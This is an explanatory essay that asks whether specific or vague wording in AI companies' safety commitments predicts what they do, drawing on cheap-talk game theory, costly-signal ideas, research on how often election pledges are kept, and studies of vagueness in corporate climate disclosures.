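Vague wording is often legally safer, so an honest company may use it as readily as an evasive one. Little research has examined whether the precision of an AI company's statements helps predict what the company will do, so most of the evidence comes from game theory, elections and corporate climate reports.

### When a listener can believe cheap talk

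In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) imagine a speaker who knows something that a listener doesn't. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. The speaker can lie without penalty, and the listener can't check whether the message is true.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented lab, knows how safe its newest model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator decides how widely Larkspur may sell the model, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the permission to match the safety. Larkspur always wants slightly more, by an amount called the bias, b. If b is 0.1, Larkspur wants a permission of 0.6 for a model whose safety is 0.5.

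Exact reports can't work here. If the regulator believed them, Larkspur would report 0.6 for that model. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.1, Larkspur would report 0.7, and so on.

Larkspur can have an interest in telling the truth if it uses only two rough messages. Suppose it calls a model "weak" if its safety is below 0.3 and "strong" if it is above. The regulator responds to "weak" by choosing 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and to "strong" by choosing 0.65, the middle of the upper range. If the model's safety is exactly 0.3, Larkspur wants the regulator to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. If the model's safety is 0.2, Larkspur wants the regulator to choose 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it is better off admitting that the model is weak.

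A listener can believe at most N different messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. When b is 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the limit is two.

| Bias (b) | Most messages a listener can believe | Where they divide the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51 and 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
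| 0.3 | 1 | Nowhere |

With b at 0.3, even two messages give 1.2, which is above the limit of 1, so no message is informative. If the regulator kept the dividing line at 0.3, Larkspur would want 0.5 for a model at 0.2. It would call the model "strong" because the regulator's response to "strong", 0.65, is closer to 0.5 than its response to the other message, 0.15. Wherever the regulator puts the line, Larkspur would call some models below it "strong", so the regulator does best to ignore Larkspur and always choose 0.5.

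A vague statement can therefore be the most specific one that a listener can rationally believe. If a critic demanded an exact figure when b was 0.1, Larkspur could supply one, but the critic would learn no more from it than from "weak" or "strong". Bad news also appears to be more informative than good news in this model, because "weak" covers only 0.3 of the scale and "strong" covers the other 0.7.

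N is only an upper limit. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* also describe "babbling", in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says and the speaker has no reason to be informative. But exact numbers become believable once somebody can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without consequences and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. Most statements by AI companies fall between them, because a lie can lead to a lawsuit or a resignation.

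Even an easy, uncheckable claim can become partly credible if it leads listeners to infer something unwelcome about the speaker. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* (2025) models companies that can tell investors they are sustainable. Some investors will pay more for such a company. But if companies with weak profits ahead make the claim more often, investors will also expect lower profits from any company that makes it. When the two effects cancel out, companies gain nothing by making the claim falsely. In US companies' earnings calls, one standard deviation more sustainability talk was associated with about 10 percent lower earnings growth over two years. This fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that struggling companies prefer to talk about something other than their earnings.

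Safety talk by AI companies might gain credibility in the same way if investors took it as a sign of slower growth. But a warning that AI is dangerously powerful can also make the company that builds it look impressive, and then investors have no reason to value the company less.

### Promises that are expensive to break

A costly signal is more convincing than cheap talk because an insincere speaker would have too much to lose by sending it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI. It describes credible signals as pledges whose makers will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if they back down. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

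The paper distinguishes four kinds of cost. A speaker can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, pay at the outset, agree to pay over time, or pay up front for something that may later earn the money back. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something comparable. Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting, so the delay was better evidence of caution than a statement would have been. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is similar.

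Some kinds of AI commitment would be much more expensive to break than others.

| Commitment | Price of breaking it | Possible way out |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a fixed sum if a model comes out before its tests are finished | The sum | Pay it and release the model |
| Let an outside evaluator check a numerical limit and publish the result | Bad publicity, and perhaps the loss of staff or customers | Change the limit, or end the evaluator's access |
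| Put the limit in a framework that California law obliges the company to follow | Up to $1 million per violation | Amend the framework first |
| Give an independent board the power to block a release | A public fight with the board | Appoint friendlier members |

The penalty for breaking a commitment has to be large compared with what the company would gain by breaking it. Larkspur promised to pay $100 million if it released a model early. If an early launch would earn $60 million, Larkspur does better to wait, but if it would earn $500 million, Larkspur does better to launch and pay. The chance of detection matters too. If Larkspur thinks it has a 50% chance of avoiding detection, the expected payment falls to $50 million, and even the $60 million launch becomes tempting.

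By this standard, California's penalty is small. Even for the smallest company subject to the law's heaviest duties, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual sales. A lawsuit may still do more damage than the fine by exposing internal documents or frightening customers.

CSET acknowledges that people can misread costly signals and that a company may compromise privacy or security by disclosing enough to be believed. Anthropic faced this conflict when it redacted METR's evidence about how fast its research was accelerating.

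### How often parties keep testable promises

Thomson and colleagues, a group of political scientists, checked whether parties kept more than 20,000 election pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. An earlier version of their study covers slightly fewer pledges but gives more detailed figures. In it, they report that parties that went on to govern at least partly fulfilled 59 percent of their pledges (5,044 of 8,547).

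| Whose pledges | At least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|
| British governing parties, all with single-party majorities | 86% |
| Swedish single-party minority governments | 87% |
| Swedish parties in a majority coalition | 68% |
| German opposition parties | 45% |
| Governing parties in all 12 countries, pledges to keep something as it was | 89% |

US presidents' parties fulfilled over 60 percent of their pledges. Voters expect much less. In 31 of 33 countries surveyed, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. In the later *Party Mandates and Democracy*, Naurin, Royed and Thomson similarly conclude that governments in most countries act on a majority of pledges most of the time.

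Whether a party keeps its promises depends heavily on whether it has to share power. The odds of a pledge being fulfilled under a coalition were about 0.3 times those under a single-party majority government. A pledge with an 80 percent chance of being fulfilled under a single-party majority would have a 53 to 58 percent chance under a coalition, other things being equal. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party had 85 percent higher odds of fulfilling its pledges than its partners did. Lacking a parliamentary majority made surprisingly little difference to parties that governed alone. One Canadian minority government lasted just over a year and still at least partly fulfilled 72 percent of its pledges.

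*Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* found that parties in Quebec fulfilled a smaller share of their pledges than Canada's federal parties did, partly because the provincial government shares money and legal powers with the federal government.

Pledges to preserve the status quo are the easiest to keep, and excluding them lowers the overall rate of kept pledges from 59 to 56 percent. An AI company's promise to do something it already does is similarly easy to keep. White House officials admitted that some companies had made such promises in 2023.

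These figures can't show that parties keep specific promises more often than vague ones, because the researchers counted only testable pledges. Parties might also save their specific promises for things they already intend to do. Thomson and colleagues doubt that parties are this selective, and point out that US Republicans regularly promised a constitutional ban on abortion that they had little chance of passing.

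The AI companies' average score of 53 percent on the White House commitments measured disclosure, so it isn't directly comparable to the 59 percent rate.

### Specific and vague climate promises

Climate researchers have compared vague and specific wording directly. They can do this because they judge a company by its greenhouse gas emissions, which can be measured even when its promises are too vague to test.

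In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) analyzed 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large companies, covering 2010 to 2020. They used ClimateBERT, a language model they trained on two million paragraphs about climate. The model picked out paragraphs that contained climate commitments and actions, then labeled each as specific or not. According to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, a paragraph counted as specific if it had detailed performance information, details of actions, or "tangible and verifiable targets".

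The cheap-talk index is the number of non-specific commitment paragraphs divided by the total number of commitment paragraphs. A company with 20 commitment paragraphs, 12 of them non-specific, scores 0.6. The index measures the share of commitment paragraphs that are vague and doesn't show how much a company has promised. That company could lower its score to 0.33 just by deleting eight vague paragraphs.

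In a summary published by the PRI, an investor network, the researchers report that commitments rose by nearly 20 percent between 2010 and 2020, while vague commitments, or "cheap talk," rose by almost 80 percent.

Bingler and colleagues found that companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions faster from 2017 to 2020, but they found no clear link over the whole period from 2010. When they counted only emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, the link between 2017 and 2020 was clear in one version of the analysis but not in another. Even the best-fitting version, which also accounted for country, industry and year, explained only about 7 percent of the differences in emissions growth. A high cheap talk index may therefore be a warning sign, but it is a poor predictor of what a particular company will do.

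Companies with more cheap talk in one year also had somewhat more environmental controversies in the news the next year. But bad news was also associated with more cheap talk, perhaps because companies wrote reassuring paragraphs to repair their reputations. These are all correlations. Poor management, for example, could cause vague reports, rising emissions and scandals without any of the three causing the others.

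Companies used more specific wording if they were under outside pressure from Climate Action 100+, a group of investors who press big polluters to change. These companies had not volunteered to be targeted. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary disclosure standard used wording that was as vague as other companies' or vaguer. IPE reported that companies in a program for externally checked targets also used vaguer wording, but in the study's own results that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

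Other studies find that the kind of detail matters. Coen, Herman and Pegram (2022) concluded that much corporate climate talk was misleading, but found that talk about operational improvements predicted better climate performance. *Climate disclosure in financial statements* found that European companies' audited accounts matched their real exposure to climate issues better than their voluntary statements did. A company can also be specific without promising anything. In *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), 42.9 percent of the companies classed as making no climate commitments still gave specific disclosures.

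Software can also mistake a description for a promise. *ESGPT* (2026) gave five language models a paragraph in which a company summarized a United Nations report on phasing out coal and expanding renewable energy. The company had not committed to any of it, but all five models, including GPT-5.1, classified the paragraph as a climate commitment or action. They might make the same mistake with an AI executive's essay on what governments should do.

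A specific target doesn't guarantee action either. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. They found that 61 percent met their targets and 9 percent missed them. The other 31 percent never disclosed the result, and the researchers call their targets "disappeared". Among the companies in this group whose results the researchers could work out, 63 percent would have missed their targets. Some may have replaced an old target with a more ambitious one, but others seem to have dropped theirs quietly.

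Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, the media reported the misses of only three, all of which had admitted it in their own reports. The researchers found no significant fall in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings after a miss, although companies had received better coverage and ratings when they announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from making a precise promise and face little penalty for breaking it, because few people checked whether it had been kept.

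### How audiences respond to vagueness

If audiences punished vague speakers, companies would have a reason to be specific. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) tested whether voters punish vague candidates. They asked 1,001 American adults how much the government should spend on services such as health and education, on a seven-point scale. Respondents then chose between a candidate who took one exact position and another who wanted to increase or cut services "but did not say how much".

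On average, vagueness cost candidates nothing. When respondents were equally far from the exact position and the middle of the vague one, 48 percent chose the vague candidate if neither had a party label, and 56 percent did so if both had one. These averages hide a large difference between two situations:

- The precise candidate stood in the middle of the vague candidate's range, so they differed only in precision. Without party labels, only 32 percent chose the vague candidate.
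- The candidates were on opposite sides of the respondent. One might want a medium cut and the other an unspecified increase, while the respondent wanted no change. Here 64 percent chose the vague candidate, who might turn out to want only a small increase.

People also guessed that vague candidates from their own party stood about a third of a step closer to their own position than the middle of the range was, but they weren't significantly more pessimistic about vague candidates from the other party. In a direct comparison, being vague gained a candidate 5.3 percentage points among members of the same party and lost none among opponents. The gain is a net change of only six people out of 114, so its exact size is uncertain.

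Vagueness doesn't always help the speaker. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas examined Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care in the 2020 presidential race. The unclear position gave her little or no advantage over two Democratic rivals, and among some respondents it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren.

More recently, Shane Littrell of Cornell University developed a scale that measures how impressed people are by empty business jargon. In four studies with 1,018 workers in the United States and Canada, he used computer-generated sentences that sounded like a real company's. People who were more impressed by them tended to score lower on analytic thinking and make worse decisions about work, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership*. This is again only a correlation, and most reassurances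 about AI, such as "We take safety seriously", are vague but have some meaning, unlike the test sentences.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

Cheap-talk theory applies even to a single company, but nobody can measure a lab's bias in practice. The simple model also assumes one speaker sending one message, while a lab addresses the same regulators, investors and staff for years. If they catch it exaggerating, they will trust it less next time, so it may be more honest than the model predicts. The model is most useful for deciding which claims to discount. A lab and its customers both want reliable software, so its reports of bugs deserve some trust. Its assurance that it doesn't need a slowdown deserves less, because its interests and the public's may differ widely on that question.

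The idea of costly signals applies well here, but leading labs can afford large sums, and being first with a new model may be worth billions. A penalty that would bankrupt an ordinary company could be too small to stop them from breaking a promise. Losing senior researchers may worry them more than any fine.

The election studies suggest asking how much control a company has over what it promises to do. A lab can publish a report on its own, like a party that governs alone, but a lab that promises an industry-wide slowdown depends on other companies, much like a junior partner in a coalition. The studies' fulfillment rates don't apply to AI companies, because these companies don't face elections.

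The climate findings are the closest match to AI because they concern companies' voluntary promises about harm to other people. But unlike emissions, risk from AI has no standard unit, and there are too few AI companies for a similar study. METR compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies. With that many, wording would have to explain about a third of the differences in behavior for the link to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If it explained 7 percent, researchers would need nearly 60 companies.

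The audience experiments used members of the public, who had little at stake and a few minutes to decide. Officials and investors can read a safety framework closely or hire someone to. But when a company they like uses a loose word such as "pace", they may still give the company the benefit of the doubt, as voters did with their own party.

Because there are few companies to compare, researchers could study individual releases instead. They could choose one practice, such as publishing a safety report on the day a model comes out, and record whether each lab did it for each new model. Then they could compare labs that had promised this specifically, promised it vaguely or not promised it at all. Twelve labs with ten releases each would provide 120 cases, although ten releases by the same lab provide less evidence than ten by different labs.
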